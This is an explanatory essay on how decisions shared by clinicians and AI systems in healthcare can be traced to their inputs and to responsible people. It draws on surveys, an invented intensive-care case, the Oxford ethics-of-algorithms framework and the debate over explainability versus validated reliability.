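# Traceability of healthcare decisions shared by clinicians and AI

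## How clinicians and AI share a decision

Hospitals and doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate patients' risks, read scans, write notes and, in at least one American state, renew prescriptions. In most of these uses, the software supplies a score, finding or draft and a doctor or nurse adds a judgement, so the patient's care depends on both. This is called a shared decision, or hybrid decision. It is different from "shared decision-making", which usually means a doctor and a patient choosing a treatment together. *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* (Pham, 2025) describes hybrid decisions similarly and points out that it can be unclear who is responsible when one goes wrong.

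A shared decision is traceable if someone can establish afterwards, from records, what went into it, what caused it and which people were responsible. Patients, regulators, courts and hospitals investigating accidents may all want to know this. When a doctor decides alone, they can read the notes and question the doctor. When software contributed, they also need to know what the program did, and another company may have built it and may have changed it since. The difficulty of tracing a decision depends a good deal on how the clinician and the software divided the work.

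### Who does what

Most AI in clinical use is either predictive or generative. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) defines predictive AI as the use of statistics and machine learning to classify patients or give each one a risk score. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new text.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI warns and the clinician acts. The intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, in Switzerland, runs a predictive model called BEACON, which raises an alarm when it calculates that a patient's circulation or breathing is likely to fail. A doctor then has to look at the patient and decide what, if anything, to do. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) followed the system for about three months. Staff tested the patient's blood for lactate, which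 tends to build up when the circulation is failing, within four hours of 74% of circulation alarms, compared with 60% of comparison periods. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have already noticed the same decline, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. A warning system can also influence care when it raises no alarm, since a doctor may take a low score as reassurance.

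In a second reading, a clinician and an AI system answer the same question about the same material. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist examines a mammogram, software analyses the same image and marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist settles any disagreement. Some systems show the marks from the start, and others show them only after the radiologist has formed a view. This timing matters to anyone who later wants to know where a finding came from. Much imaging AI does less than this. TechTarget's *KLAS*, an article on a KLAS Research survey of 1,742 healthcare organisations, lists stroke, mammography and cardiology as the main areas of use. In these areas, the software mostly flags urgent cases so that a specialist sees them sooner.

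Generative AI introduced a arrangement in which software writes a draft and a clinician signs it. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has used it since 2024 to draft radiology reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*. Radiologists review the drafts and remain responsible for the final decision. The most common form is ambient documentation, in which a program records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a visit note. These notes influence later decisions because the next doctor relies partly on them to treat the patient, so an omission that the signing doctor overlooks can affect treatment weeks later.

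Finally, the AI may act while a human reviews only some of the cases. Utah is testing this with prescription renewals and has waived some of its rules to allow the trial. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew any of about 190 medicines through Doctronic, a company whose software asks the patient a few questions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how human review is meant to decrease. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it.

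The rollout has been slower than planned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors were still checking the AI's work. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has started an independent review. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

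### How common each form is

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides the fullest national figures, based on answers from 2,203 American hospitals between April and October 2025. About 81% of the hospitals used AI, and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The American Medical Association surveyed individual doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and 72% said they used at least one AI tool. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

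The table matches each form of sharing with the nearest items in the two surveys. The wording of the items differs, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Form of sharing | Nearest survey items | US hospitals, 2025 | US physicians, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI warns, clinician acts | Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% | no figure |
| AI gives a second reading | Hospitals: help with reading images. Physicians: assistive diagnosis | 55% | 17% |
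| AI drafts, clinician signs | Hospitals: ambient visit notes. Physicians: billing codes, charts or visit notes | 73% | 28% |
| AI drafts, clinician signs | Replies to patients' messages | 42% | 19% |
| AI drafts, clinician signs | Hospitals: discharge summaries. Physicians: discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 34% | 30% |
| AI acts, human reviews some cases | None | no figure | no figure |

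The hospital figures are much higher because a hospital can report a use even if only one department has the tool, while the physician survey counts individual doctors, only about a quarter of whom gave a hospital as their practice setting. Eliciting Insights' *Health Systems Accelerate AI Adoption, with 67% Increase in Multi-Solution Deployment* (2026), a smaller survey of 120 health systems, reported rates close to those in the hospital column, with 68% using AI for visit notes and 36% for draft replies to patients. None of these surveys measured what share of decisions about patients involves AI, so the table doesn't distinguish a hospital that runs a risk score on every inpatient from one that is trying it on a single ward.

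In the AMA survey, physicians most often reported using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care (39%), a use that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four forms. A doctor who asks a chatbot which antibiotic the guidelines recommend is getting something between a second reading and a reference book. If the doctor asks on a personal phone, the hospital has no record of the question or the answer. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they used AI daily.

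AI that acts largely by itself still appears to be rare in patient care. In the 2025 KLAS survey, only one organisation reported active use of agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The number has probably grown since then. Utah's programme was the first in the country with state approval for an AI system to take part legally in decisions on renewing prescriptions, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

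### Health records, model versions and log records

An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital keeps a patient's data, orders and notes, and doctors use it to look up test results, prescribe and sign their plans. Many AI tools take their data from it, but they often come from a different company. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 75% of the hospitals with AI had tools from their health-record company, 88% had tools from other companies and 51% had developed some themselves. For reading images, 73% of the hospitals that used AI relied entirely on sources other than their health-record company. The traces of a single decision may therefore be spread across several systems controlled by several firms.

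A model version is the exact state of an AI model, including its settings, at the time of use. The product's name is not enough to identify the version, because developers retrain their models and hospitals change how they run them. In Bern, many of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are at the bedside anyway, and the hospital stopped passing those alarms on to them. The same model monitored patients who arrived the day before and the day after that change, but with different settings, so their doctors could have received different warnings. With generative AI, the settings include the standing instructions that a hospital or supplier gives the model before any user types anything.

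A log record is an automatically written entry that describes one event, such as one use of a model. It might include the time, the patient, the model version, the input data and the result. The Bern trial produced 223,840 log records for 212 patients in 114 days, more than a thousand per patient. An audit trail is the ordered set of records from which someone can reconstruct a decision. Health-record software already logs what its users do and when, but Noori and colleagues note that these logs do not capture the use of AI models.

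### An invented case

The following case is invented, but it is based on a real finding from Bern, where BEACON's risk scores fell as a patient's latest blood test grew older, even when the patient was about to deteriorate.

A 67-year-old woman is in intensive care with pneumonia. A predictive model recalculates her risk of circulatory failure every few minutes, and a bedside screen shows it as a score. One of the model's inputs is her blood lactate level. A nurse took the last sample at two in the morning. The result was normal, and nobody has ordered another test.

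By ten in the evening that result is 20 hours old. The score is low because the test is old. Doctors tend to order frequent tests for patients who worry them, so the model has learned to associate long gaps between tests with low risk. The screen shows the score without the age of the data behind it. The junior doctor on the night shift sees the score, examines the patient, and finds her slightly more breathless than recorded that afternoon, but tells the consultant, the senior specialist in charge, that she is stable and at low risk. The consultant reviews her chart and signs a plan not to escalate treatment. She will stay on the same oxygen and fluids, with no drugs to support her blood pressure and no new blood tests before the morning round. Her blood pressure collapses at two in the morning.

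The patient might have deteriorated whatever the doctors had done, but her family and the hospital will still want to know what the decision was based on. The consultant signed the plan, which drew on a score, an old lactate result, a junior doctor's examination and the consultant's own reading of the chart. The consultant may have weighed all of these, or may have let the low score outweigh the breathlessness. The second would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence is reason to reject it.

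The signature also doesn't settle who is responsible for the decision. In this case, the consultant signed the plan, the junior doctor passed on the score, the hospital installed the model and a company built it. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory measures that might increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks had the best average rank.

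## Traceability in the ethics of algorithms

The family in the invented case wants to know why the patient's treatment stayed the same that night and who should answer for it. Ethics researchers ask similar questions about algorithms of every kind, including those used in banks and courts. Several reviews of AI in healthcare start from a framework in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the academic debate by a group based at the University of Oxford. The survey sorts the ethical problems that algorithms raise into six concerns, one of which is traceability.

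Mittelstadt and colleagues began by describing how a decision-making algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, which then leads a person, or the software itself, to act. In the intensive care case, the data included a 20-hour-old blood test, the evidence was a low risk score, and the action was a plan to leave the treatment alone. Traceability applies to all five concerns. Three are about the evidence, and the group called these epistemic, or to do with knowledge. The other two are about the action and its effects, which makes them normative, or to do with right and wrong.

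### The five concerns in clinical use

Evidence is inconclusive when it makes something probable without establishing it. *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care* (Morley, Machado and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a smartwatch that reports an irregular heartbeat. The wearer may have a heart problem, the watch may have misread the signal, or its standard for a normal rhythm may not suit that person. *The Medicine Revolution Through Artificial Intelligence* (Marques, Almeida and Pereira, 2024) mentions athletes, whose healthy heart rhythms can differ from the norm.

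Evidence is inscrutable when the people relying on it cannot properly inspect it. For instance, a doctor may be unable to see which data a hospital program used to recommend a drug dose. If the data don't suit the patient, or the program has a bug, the patient may get too much or too little of the drug.

Misguided evidence comes from faulty or unsuitable data. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program for cancer care, was widely used in China although its training data were mainly Western, and Morley and colleagues report that it did worse for Chinese patients. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a 2021 update of the Oxford framework by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes a similar mismatch at a rural clinic that adopts a research hospital's algorithm. The algorithm's advice on how to allocate care is wrong because it is based on the hospital's resources rather than the clinic's.

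The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* points out that an outcome can be unfair even if the evidence behind it is sound. An algorithm might learn to prioritise patients who are likely to do well. If patients from ethnic minorities have done worse in the past, perhaps because they received worse care, the algorithm will give new patients from those groups lower priority, and its predictions may well be accurate. Tsamados and colleagues cite a case in the United States, where prediction algorithms covering millions of patients led to measurably better care for white patients than for comparable Black patients. Unfairness can also start with the data. The Council of Europe notes that clinical trials have historically over-represented white men, so their results are less likely to hold for women and people of colour.

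Transformative effects are changes in how people understand or organise something, often without obvious harm. Morley and colleagues give the example of a personal health app that collects data in the background and turns them into advice. Its users have little idea what the app collects or how it produces the advice, so they cannot easily challenge it. They may gradually lose some control over decisions about their own health, even though no single piece of advice harms them.

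### Tracing the cause and tracing the responsibility

Mittelstadt and colleagues added traceability because a complete ethical assessment requires more than identifying one of these five problems; someone also has to trace what caused the harm and who was responsible for it. Both are difficult to trace with algorithms because many people write and revise the software, and it processes large volumes of data that other people collected for other purposes. An error can enter at any of these points and surface much later in a different organisation.

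The Council of Europe's version of the framework includes an earlier step, detecting the harm. This was easy in the intensive care case because the patient's blood pressure collapsed. When an algorithm puts some groups lower on a waiting list, each patient sees only their own place, so the harm stays hidden until someone compares the groups.

Tracing a cause and tracing responsibility are separate tasks, and an investigation can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose the hospital in the invented case recorded the age of the lactate result, the model version and every score from that evening. Engineers run the model again and confirm that the score was low because the test was old. The consultant says frankly that the low score was decisive. The hospital now knows what caused the decision.

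The hospital still doesn't know who was responsible. The company may have known about the flaw and kept quiet, or it may have sent a warning that the hospital never passed on. Somebody chose a screen that showed the score without the age of the data. The junior doctor called the patient stable even though the patient had become more breathless, and the consultant could have asked for a new test. More log records might fill in some of the facts, but the hospital also needs to judge what each of them should have done.

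A court can hold someone liable for harm even when nobody knows what caused it. Morley and colleagues imagine a heart monitor that sends its results to a clinician, who gives the patient advice that turns out to be harmful. The law, as they described it in 2020, would probably treat the algorithm as a diagnostic aid, like a blood test, and hold the clinician liable. They doubt that the clinician would be the right person to hold liable, since the clinician may have had no way to check the algorithm's result. It might still be unknown whether the sensor, the code, the training data or the clinician's reasoning was at fault, and the same fault could then harm the next patient.

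### Is traceability a question of knowledge?

Mittelstadt and colleagues left traceability out of the epistemic group, which seems odd because finding a cause is a matter of knowledge. One defence is that the three epistemic concerns are narrower, covering only how well an algorithm's evidence supports its conclusion when someone acts on it. Traceability is about what other people can find out later about the whole episode, including parts that didn't involve the algorithm, such as what the junior doctor told the consultant. A model's evidence could be strong, intelligible and based on good data, and the decision would still be untraceable if nobody recorded it.

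There is also a good case for calling traceability epistemic, because a trace is itself evidence and can be defective in the same three ways as an algorithm's output. A log that shows a low score followed by a plan not to escalate doesn't prove that the score led to the plan. A log as long as the one from Bern may be unreadable without special tools. And a log might record when a blood result reached the software instead of when the nurse took the sample, which would hide the problem that mattered in the invented case. On this view, traceability is a demand for good evidence about decisions, and better records could in principle satisfy it.

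This view works for causes but only partly for responsibility. To assign responsibility, an investigator needs facts, such as what the consultant saw and whether anyone had warned the hospital. But someone must also judge whether a consultant ought to ask how old the data behind a score are, which can't be determined from the facts of that night alone. Tsamados and colleagues' description of traceability as relevant for both epistemic and normative purposes seems better. Finding a cause is epistemic, but finding someone responsible also requires judging the same facts against a standard of conduct.

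A hospital that treats traceability as purely a matter of knowledge will probably spend its money on logging and leave the duties of the people involved as vague as before. Some medical writing already leans towards this view. Marques and colleagues use the Oxford categories but define traceability as the ability to track and understand what an AI system did, including how it reached a conclusion. They discuss who should take the blame when a professional has merely validated an AI's decision, but under a separate heading. Under their definition, a lack of traceability is hard to distinguish from inscrutable evidence, and a hospital could meet it without being able to say who was responsible for anything.

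### What the 2021 update changed

Tsamados and colleagues searched for work published between November 2016 and March 2020. They found 4,891 papers, reviewed 118 of them in full, and drew on 37 other articles and books. They kept all six concerns from the 2016 review and concluded that the categories were still valid. Two of them, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, had also helped write that review, so they were partly judging their own work. The only gap they identified in the categories was the growing interest in using AI for socially good ends.

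They give more weight to the organisations around the algorithm in explaining why tracing is hard. Once a data broker has sold personal data, its original source is often impossible to find, because brokers protect trade secrets and mix real data with computer-generated data. A hospital doesn't have this problem with a lactate level it measured itself, but a developer that bought some of its training data might. The software's history can be just as hard to recover, because developers who keep reprogramming an algorithm after its release can blur the record of its changes.

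People's behaviour can also make decisions harder to trace. Organisations sometimes blame an algorithm for their own conduct, a practice philosophers call agency laundering. Automation bias among clinicians similarly makes it harder to say afterwards whose decision it was.

Tsamados and colleagues also reviewed possible remedies, and the evidence for them was thin. DeepMind Health, Google's medical AI business, had an independent review panel with unrestricted access to the company, but Google ended the arrangement in 2019. In their view, such a panel could not supervise everything alone anyway. Another proposal is for organisations to test their algorithms and take responsibility for them, however opaque they are. Others would seek the same public scrutiny for algorithmic decisions as for human ones. This would help in a hospital only if people already knew how closely to scrutinise a doctor's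 decision, and the proposal includes no guidance on that.

### The healthcare versions

Morley and colleagues applied the 2016 map to medicine, starting from about 147 papers. They set aside problems that affect digital health in general, such as privacy and consent, and looked for those specific to AI. Their main addition was six "levels of abstraction", points of view from which only some features of a thing are visible, much as a buyer, an architect and a plumber notice different things about the same house.

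The table gives the entries for traceability.

| Level | What a lack of traceability leads to, according to Morley and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Individual | Others may blame patients for their own ill health |
| Interpersonal (such as doctor and patient) | No separate entry; the table refers to the institutional level |
| Group (such as a family or population) | Some groups may appear more irresponsible about their health than others |
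| Institutional | Unclear liability may stop hospitals adopting AI, or some groups may take more of the blame |
| Sectoral | No separate entry; the table refers to the institutional level |
| Societal | Society has to settle liability and risk through regulation, and some groups may have less say than others |

Their main example is another heart monitor, but this one advises the wearer directly. It calculates a "heart health score", prompts the wearer to track their activity and diet, and recommends changes. If the wearer later has heart failure, others may conclude that the wearer was a bad user who ignored good advice. But the device, its code or its training data may have been faulty, and without a trace nobody can tell.

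The same mistake can systematically affect whole groups. Heart-rate monitors tend to be less accurate on darker skin, so people of colour may get worse advice. If their health then fails to improve, they may look careless as a group, and insurers could start to treat them as if they were.

A better trace would protect a wearer whose device failed, but it would also produce solid evidence against a wearer who ignored the advice. Morley and colleagues are uneasy about that use too. They object to building a system that can blame patients for their illness, even when the facts are right, because bad habits often have social causes and medicine has traditionally treated people regardless of their choices. So the case for tracing a decision to the clinicians and companies behind it doesn't automatically extend to tracing an illness to the patient.

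At the institutional level, responsibility becomes a question of liability. Morley and colleagues ask whether a hospital should have a policy that lets clinicians overrule an algorithm, whether the buyer should have checked the product's accuracy, and whether the regulator should have caught the fault. They also cite a prediction that clinicians were very unlikely to take up such tools until someone resolved these questions. That prediction has not held up well. Most American hospitals now use AI, although the doctors in the AMA survey still wanted clear liability rules.

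The two missing entries are a weakness for anyone studying shared decisions. At the interpersonal level, the junior doctor tells the consultant that the patient is stable, and the consultant decides how far to rely on a colleague who has already seen the score. A hospital's liability policy doesn't describe that conversation. Two people can make a bad decision even when both follow the rules, if each leaves the checking to the other. The Council of Europe notes that those who work with algorithms often assume that someone else will take ethical responsibility.

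In *The Ethics of AI in Health Care*, Morley and Floridi (2024) keep the six levels but change the account of where the difficulty comes from. They attribute traceability concerns to the "black box" nature of the AI development pipeline, the whole process by which companies gather data and build and test a model. They argue that the opacity of this process weakens the existing means of holding people to account. In 2020, Morley and colleagues had already called the chain of people behind a medical AI product opaque, but the idea is central in the 2024 work. This is a useful correction for hospitals, because a hospital can log every score it receives without knowing which patients the company trained the model on or what its tests found.

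Both of them also contributed to Fondazione Giorgio Cini's *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2024 symposium in Venice. Its main article sets out five things that health systems need before they can use AI ethically. The closest to traceability, which is not listed by name, is "validated outcomes with meaningful accountability". Pairing outcomes with accountability is sensible because a hospital that never checks how its patients fare will miss many of the harms it would need to trace.

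### Dividing responsibility, and how much tracing is enough

Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledged a large gap in the work they surveyed, which offered no method for dividing responsibility across a mixed network of people and algorithms. The later versions describe this gap in more detail but do not close it. Morley and colleagues want everyone in an algorithm's supply chain to be accountable "proportionately and appropriately", but they don't explain how to work out the proportions.

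The nearest thing to a method is a proposal by Floridi that Tsamados and colleagues summarise. By default, everyone whose actions helped cause the outcome is fully morally responsible, whatever they intended, but this default can be overridden. The purpose is to get mistakes corrected, and being responsible doesn't imply punishment. In the invented case, the company, the hospital and both doctors would all start fully responsible. Records would then matter, because the company would presumably have to produce the warning it had sent in order to be excused. But the summary includes no rule for what is enough to override the default. The proposal also doesn't divide responsibility, because everyone starts with all of it. It may suit a hospital that wants each party to fix its part of the problem, but it would be much less useful to a court that had to split the damages.

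The framework also sets no threshold for a good enough trace. Morley and colleagues end with 11 considerations for policymakers, including ways to report harm and seek redress, and openness about how AI tools shape decisions. These are topics for rules, and Morley and colleagues say that what the rules should cover is still an open question. Mittelstadt and colleagues drew up the 2016 map to organise a debate, so it would be unfair to fault it for this. The map is still a reminder to an investigator who has found a bug that someone has yet to work out who was responsible.

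How much tracing is enough depends on its purpose. Engineers who want to repair the model in the invented case need its inputs and version, and probably other patients' records too, because in one patient's log an old test and a low score could easily look like a coincidence. The Council of Europe distinguishes errors of design from errors of operation. A model that lowers its scores as blood tests age has an error of design, which can affect every patient it monitors. A hearing into the consultant's conduct would need different evidence, including what the screen showed, what the junior doctor said, and whether the consultant had the time and means to question the score. Records that let the engineers fix the model within a day might contain almost none of this.

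## Tracing a decision to its inputs, and whether that requires an explanation

A shared decision is traceable to its inputs if a reviewer can use the records to determine which patient data the AI received, how old the data were, which model version was used, what it output, what the software displayed to the clinician, and what someone then did. The reviewer needs enough clinical and technical knowledge to read the records, but shouldn't have to rely on the memories of the people involved.

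In the intensive care case, the reviewer would look for the normal lactate result, the time the nurse took the sample, the model version, the low score, a copy of the screen and the signed plan. The copy of the screen is easy to forget, but the doctors saw only a score, while the model's data also included the time of the blood test. A reviewer with only the model's log might wrongly conclude that the consultant had seen how old the result was.

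This definition doesn't require anyone to know why the model turned those data into a low score. Whether it should require that is part of a long argument in medicine about relying on software that nobody can explain.

### Wider definitions

*Outlining Traceability* (2021), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, defines traceability more broadly, drawing on AI principles and policy documents from around the world. Kroll says that tracing a system means establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. A hospital that met only the narrower definition could discover that the low score came from a 20-hour-old test. To meet Kroll's definition, someone would also have to find out how the model came to treat old tests as reassuring, whether the company had checked for this, and whether it had intended the model for patients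 with so few tests.

Other guidance from the same year is similarly broad. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends traceability to a system's development, testing and operation, its users' behaviour, and auditing. The US Defense Department's "traceable" principle, reproduced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI* (2021), requires the relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how developers made it, so it concerns what people know as much as what they record.

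Engineers use the word in yet another way. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes several official definitions. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for software engineering, traceability is the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement, the part of the system that meets it and the test that checks it. A design principle from NIST, the American standards agency, concerns tracing security-relevant actions to whoever they were carried out for. A product could satisfy both even if no one could tell which blood test produced a score.

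The narrower definition is better for judging a single decision, since a reviewer can check each item. A hospital can meet most of its requirements alone, whereas only the company can document how it built the model. The model version connects the two kinds of record, because a reviewer who knows which version ran also knows which of the company's documents to request.

Identifying the version can be hard. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models. By default, none recorded a digital fingerprint of everything that shapes a model's behaviour, including its instructions, tools and settings. This fingerprint is a code calculated from the configuration, so it changes whenever the configuration does. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents assigned fixed version numbers, but these labels can be wrong. In one system that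 Azarang examined, the software's fingerprints were correct while the release label had been wrong for 12 releases in a row.

### Finding the inputs, rerunning the model and explaining the result

Finding the inputs to a decision, running the same model on them again to get the same output, and explaining why they led to that output are three separate tasks. Transparency is different from all three because it means that people can inspect how the software works, which they may be able to do even if nobody keeps a record of its use.

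Suppose a hospital logs everything about a deep neural network, a model with so many internal values that nobody can follow its calculations. The hospital can find the inputs behind a score and, if it has kept the exact version of the model, can normally reproduce the score. It can't explain the score, but it can experiment by rerunning the model. For example, engineers could give the lactate result a more recent time, change nothing else, and see whether the score rises. This would show whether the time of the result affected that patient's score, but not how the network calculated it.

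Suppose a nurse adds up points for a patient's pulse, temperature and breathing rate and tells the doctor the total, but nobody writes any of it down. The scoring rule is easy to explain. But a fast pulse and a high temperature can produce the same total, and nobody can find out later which the patient had or whether the nurse added correctly.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can answer the same question differently each time because they often choose their words partly at random. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each. Depending on the model, an average of 73% to 96% of the runs gave the same answer. If a hospital has stored the question, the patient's data and the reply, a reviewer can still find the inputs when a second run gives a different reply. The hospital has to keep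 the original reply because it may never get the same one again.

| Case | Can a reviewer find the inputs? | Can anyone reproduce the output? | Can anyone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model, fully logged | Yes | Usually, if the hospital kept that version | No, though experiments can show what mattered |
| Simple score that nobody logged | No | No | Only the general rule |
| Language model, input and reply stored | Yes | Not reliably | Not reliably |

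Records made at the time of a decision matter more than the ability to reconstruct its inputs later. Burgess (2019) argues in *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* that people can trace events in a computer system to their causes if its parts report enough, but generally can't work out the system's earlier state from its present one. Similarly, if the laboratory corrects a blood result the next morning, a patient's chart may show only the corrected value, so the reviewer needs a copy of what the model received the night before.

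Burgess also compares a traveller's log, which follows one item of data through all the programs that handled it, with a checkpoint's log, which lists everything that passed through one place. Most logs are checkpoint logs. A hospital's laboratory system, health record and AI model may each keep a good one, but it can still be difficult to follow a single blood result through all three.

Tracing and understanding are separate problems, because an organisation that understands its software but keeps no logs needs a different remedy from one that has full logs and an opaque model. Some writers treat them as the same thing. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) combines traceability and comprehensibility because both depend on an organisation knowing what its system does and being able to explain it. But one person interviewed for the study complained that colleagues copied AI-generated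 text into their work with no trace of where it came from, which a better explanation from the AI wouldn't have fixed.

Even finding the inputs is harder when software acts in several steps, because the software collects some of them itself. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent that can read files and send messages, therefore defines traceability to include the agent's intermediate decisions, memory and tool use. For an AI system that renews prescriptions, the equivalent might be a record of which questions it asked the patient and which list of medicines it consulted.

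### The argument from grounds

Why should a hospital be able to find the inputs at all? One argument starts from what people owe each other when they act on evidence:

1. Anyone who acts on evidence in a grave matter must be able to give the grounds.
2. In a shared decision, the AI's output is among the grounds.
3. The worth of that output depends on its inputs.
4. So the inputs must be recoverable.

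One objection to the opening premise is that doctors often can't give the grounds for their decisions. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate without being able to say why, and may be right. The reasons doctors do give may be plausible stories they put together afterwards. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that it is a mistake to hold medical AI to a higher standard of transparency than people, whose decisions nobody can properly inspect either.

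The premise still holds despite this objection if giving the grounds means saying what one relied on. When a doctor says "She is more breathless than this afternoon", a colleague can weigh that, even if neither of them knows how the doctor's brain turned it into worry. A hunch also tends to lead to an examination or a test, which leaves a record. Software can store its inputs automatically, which a brain can't, so it is reasonable to expect more of software in this respect. However, the objection does rule out a stronger version of the premise, in which doctors would have to explain how each piece of evidence led to the decision, because few could do that.

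The premise also applies only to grave matters. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) gives a low-risk example from Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital in Denmark, where an opaque algorithm scores knee arthritis to help triage patients referred for an MRI. An error there could still matter to the patient, but much less than an error in intensive care.

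Someone might also deny that the AI's output was among the grounds. The consultant in the invented case could say that the plan rested on the chart and the junior doctor's examination, and that the score made no difference. This may be true, but the consultant might not know. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that people tend to overestimate the reliability of systems that support their decisions, and someone who does so may sincerely believe that the decision was their own. A record of what the screen showed can't establish whether the score made a difference, but it can establish that the score was available as a ground, and an investigator can ask the consultant about it. If the score never appeared on the consultant's screen and nobody mentioned it, the premise is false for the consultant and the argument doesn't apply.

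A more serious objection to the claim that an output's worth depends on its inputs is that doctors constantly rely on what experts tell them. A surgeon trusts a radiologist's report because radiologists are usually right, without retracing how the radiologist recognised the tumour. Similarly, a good enough record might be all a doctor needs to trust an AI system.

But reliability is an average over many cases, and the inputs help show whether it applies to this one. A model that is right 95% of the time when blood tests are recent may be much worse when they are 20 hours old. Even a surgeon who relies on the radiologist has to know that the report is about the right patient and a recent scan, which is why radiology reports include the patient's identity and the scan date. Durán and Jongsma defend relying on opaque algorithms, but in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) they write that physicians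 should at least be able to understand the input data and its quality, and to judge whether an output is reasonable.

The conclusion also goes a little beyond the premises. A doctor might have known all the inputs at the time and acted well, and losing the records a year later wouldn't make the decision worse. To show that the inputs must remain recoverable, the argument needs a further premise, that a doctor has a duty to give the grounds for a decision to people who may ask later, such as the patient's family. Most people would probably accept this premise for grave decisions, but it doesn't settle how long the duty lasts.

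Finding the inputs doesn't show that they were good enough, either. Azarang calls this further property justifiability, which means that the evidence available at the time warranted the step someone took. A complete trace of the intensive care case might show that the evidence did not warrant the step.

### Is proven reliability enough?

The argument from grounds supports only the requirement that a decision's inputs be recoverable. Many ethicists also hold that a doctor shouldn't act on an AI system's output without some explanation of it. Gerdes calls this the explanation view and contrasts it with the validation view that careful testing is what justifies using a system.

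The validation view has a strong case in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because in theory this would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. If an opaque system detects disease more accurately than an understandable one, choosing the understandable one means missing disease in some patients.

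Durán and Jongsma turn this into a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. For example, they could trust an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability would come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results are only artefacts of the model, its record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

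They also argue that explanations of opaque algorithms don't achieve their purpose. Suppose one program classifies skin cancers, and a second explains the results by relating them to the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor sees an appealing picture but has no reason to believe it represents what the first program did. To check, the doctor would need an explanation of the second program, and so on.

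This argument works well against a doctor who accepts the picture without question, but less well against explanations in general. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, the second program would deserve trust if it reliably predicted how the first would respond to different moles. The problem also doesn't arise for a model simple enough to read directly. Gerdes reports computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that researchers have neglected such models because they assume simpler models are always less accurate.

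Véliz and colleagues, four philosophers, raise a different problem: a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine an algorithm that gives more serious cancer diagnoses to patients from a postal area with a toxic factory. It is right to do so until the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears. After that, it may overstate the danger, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. Unnecessary surgery is hard to notice because removing a harmless tumour looks like a successful treatment. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the problem. Records of the inputs would also help, at least once someone suspected the factory, because the hospital could find every patient whose postal area had affected the diagnosis.

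The same philosophers question the comparison with aspirin, because the way aspirin works doesn't change, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data, and people decide how algorithms work. The comparison also doesn't justify doing without records. Doctors used aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked, but a hospital that gives a drug of unknown mechanism still records the drug, the dose and the time.

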